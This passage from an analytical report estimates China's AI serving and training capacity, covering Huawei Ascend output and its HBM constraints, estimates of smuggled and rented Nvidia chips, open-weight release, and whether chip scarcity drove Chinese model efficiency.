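| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM | 3.2 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | up to 4 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | up to 4 |

Half of the Huawei chips have slow memory. Huawei designed them for prefill, which needs less memory bandwidth than decode, so it can save its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for decode. But a third of the year's production depends on foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile of that memory to run out in 2026. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

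These percentages compare arithmetic speed, which understates what Huawei's chips can add to serving capacity. The bandwidths of Huawei's chips in the table total at most 3.9 million terabytes per second, or about 8% of the 47 million that Nvidia's 5.9 million chips would have if each matched a B300. Ryan Cunningham (2026) similarly estimates in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that a GB300 does the work of about three 950DTs in inference, but eight to ten in training.

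Cunningham applied this kind of estimate to DeepSeek. In the leaked transcript, Liang Wenfeng puts DeepSeek's allocation at about 16,000 Huawei chips. Cunningham calculates that these could realistically process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day if most requests went to the small V4 Flash model, or 3.1 to 4.8 trillion with the larger V4 Pro. Paying customers seem to use between 3 and 10 trillion a day. DeepSeek could probably serve all of them with Flash on Huawei chips, but perhaps not with Pro, and its free chatbot needs capacity too. Cunningham also assumes that the software works well, whereas Epoch AI had earlier described the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable.

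Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates from satellite images and company disclosures that a data centre in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents, using Huawei's older 910B and 910C chips. Bogaart and colleagues call it one of China's largest, yet it has less than 5% of the compute that OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Epoch AI projects that the site will have 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, which is slow growth for an industry whose total compute has been growing 2.6-fold a year.

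### Smuggled chips

Stewart describes trade data that point to smuggling through Malaysia. From April 2024 to June 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, at prices typical of AI servers, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap of more than $3 billion fits a pattern in known smuggling cases but doesn't prove that the servers were smuggled.

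Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China from all countries through 2025, about a third of the country's compute, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two methods. The first starts with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents reported in criminal cases and the news, allows for false allegations, and assumes that only about a quarter of smuggling becomes public, which gives 530,000. The second multiplies the number of black-market dealers by their typical sales, which gives 700,000. Both rely heavily on news reports, some of which may describe the same chips, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods used separate sources.

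Two cases make up almost nine tenths of the alleged total. In the first, American prosecutors accuse a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro of organizing a $2.5 billion scheme to send its servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia. Fortune (2026) reports that he has pleaded not guilty. The second involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, of which Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. If the missing 50,000 are somewhere other than China, the documented total would fall by more than a third.

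Most other documented cases are much smaller. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, traced 50 shipments worth a total of $13.4 million through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. Adding the $3 billion Malaysian gap to the Supermicro case could count some servers twice.

### Chips rented in Southeast Asia

Companies that rent chips abroad don't need to smuggle them. Fortune (2025) describes a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, planning to build models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home. Serving models from abroad is simpler than building them there, because requests from customers outside China can go straight to the foreign data centre.

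Nobody has published a good estimate of how much capacity Chinese companies rent. investingLive (2026) mentions an industry estimate that hundreds of thousands of chips had gone to Chinese companies' overseas units, which would put this route in the same range as smuggling. When the Commerce Department restricted rentals in November 2026, it didn't say how much compute was involved (EconoTimes, *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad*, 2026). Megaspeed may have contributed to both routes, since it is also suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to its chips (McQue, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, 2026).

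### Letting other companies serve the model

Moonshot planned to release K3's weights about a week after it paused subscriptions. Once a model's weights are public, an American cloud company with Blackwell chips can serve it, and the developer's own chips no longer limit how widely people use it. Chip export controls don't prevent this, because the chips never go to China.

The developer gives up most of the revenue in return, because customers pay the host. It could recover some of it through commercial licences such as those Chen describes. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* lists licensing fees among Chinese companies' five sources of AI revenue.

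Access to other companies' serving capacity seems to be more a benefit of open release than the reason for it. Alibaba began releasing its models in 2023, and Lin recalled that it published one small early model because students couldn't afford the compute to experiment with larger ones. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026) emphasises that open models allow cheap use of AI across China's factories and logistics networks. Alibaba has been keeping its strongest models closed, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*. A company that mainly wanted others to supply its serving capacity would release its largest models first, because they need the most capacity.

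### Whether scarcity helped

Some people in the industry argue that the shortage has made Chinese AI better. Lin said that developers with few chips have to design their algorithms and infrastructure together, while richer ones have little reason to. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* connects limits on chips with the growing use of efficient open models, and reports that Chinese chips have begun to serve popular models.

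Recent model designs give this view some support. *Qwen3-Next employs hybrid attention for long context inputs* describes an Alibaba model that uses only 3 billion of its 80 billion parameters for each token and runs more than ten times faster on inputs above 32,000 tokens. NVIDIA says that in a later model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, three of every four layers compress earlier text into a fixed-size store, so the KV cache grows much more slowly during a long agent session.

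Scarcity is not the only possible reason for Chinese developers' focus on efficiency. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* traces part of DeepSeek's skill to High-Flyer, the trading firm it grew out of. Such firms spend heavily on making data centres faster because they can lose trades to tiny delays. High-Flyer had bought more than 10,000 Nvidia A100s by mid-2022, before the first controls on AI chips. American developers also want to cut serving costs, but they rarely publish their designs, so it is hard to tell whether Chinese models are more efficient.

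Moonshot's Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters for each token, by Cunningham's account, while K2.6 used 32 billion, so K3 needs more than three times as much arithmetic per token for its parameters. Moonshot evidently thought a better model was worth the extra computation, but it ran short of serving capacity almost immediately.

The argument that export controls have helped China's chip industry is stronger, because buyers who can't get Nvidia's chips mostly have to buy Chinese ones. Meituan, a delivery company, says it trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters on more than 50,000 domestic chips, and Cunningham finds this technically plausible. Shares in CXMT, China's largest memory maker, rose nearly 500% on their first day of trading. The worldwide memory shortage must have contributed to that rise, and the government was supporting domestic chips anyway. Nobody can observe how large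 the industry would have become without the controls.

New chip supplies may help separate the effects of limited chips from those of weak demand. Rhodium Group reports that shipments of H200s to China began in August 2026. Chinese developers should be able to sell the added capacity at roughly current prices if chips were the main limit, but they will have to cut prices again if the main limit was customers' unwillingness to pay. The new limits on rented chips will make the results harder to interpret, because they could reduce capacity abroad while H200s add it at home.
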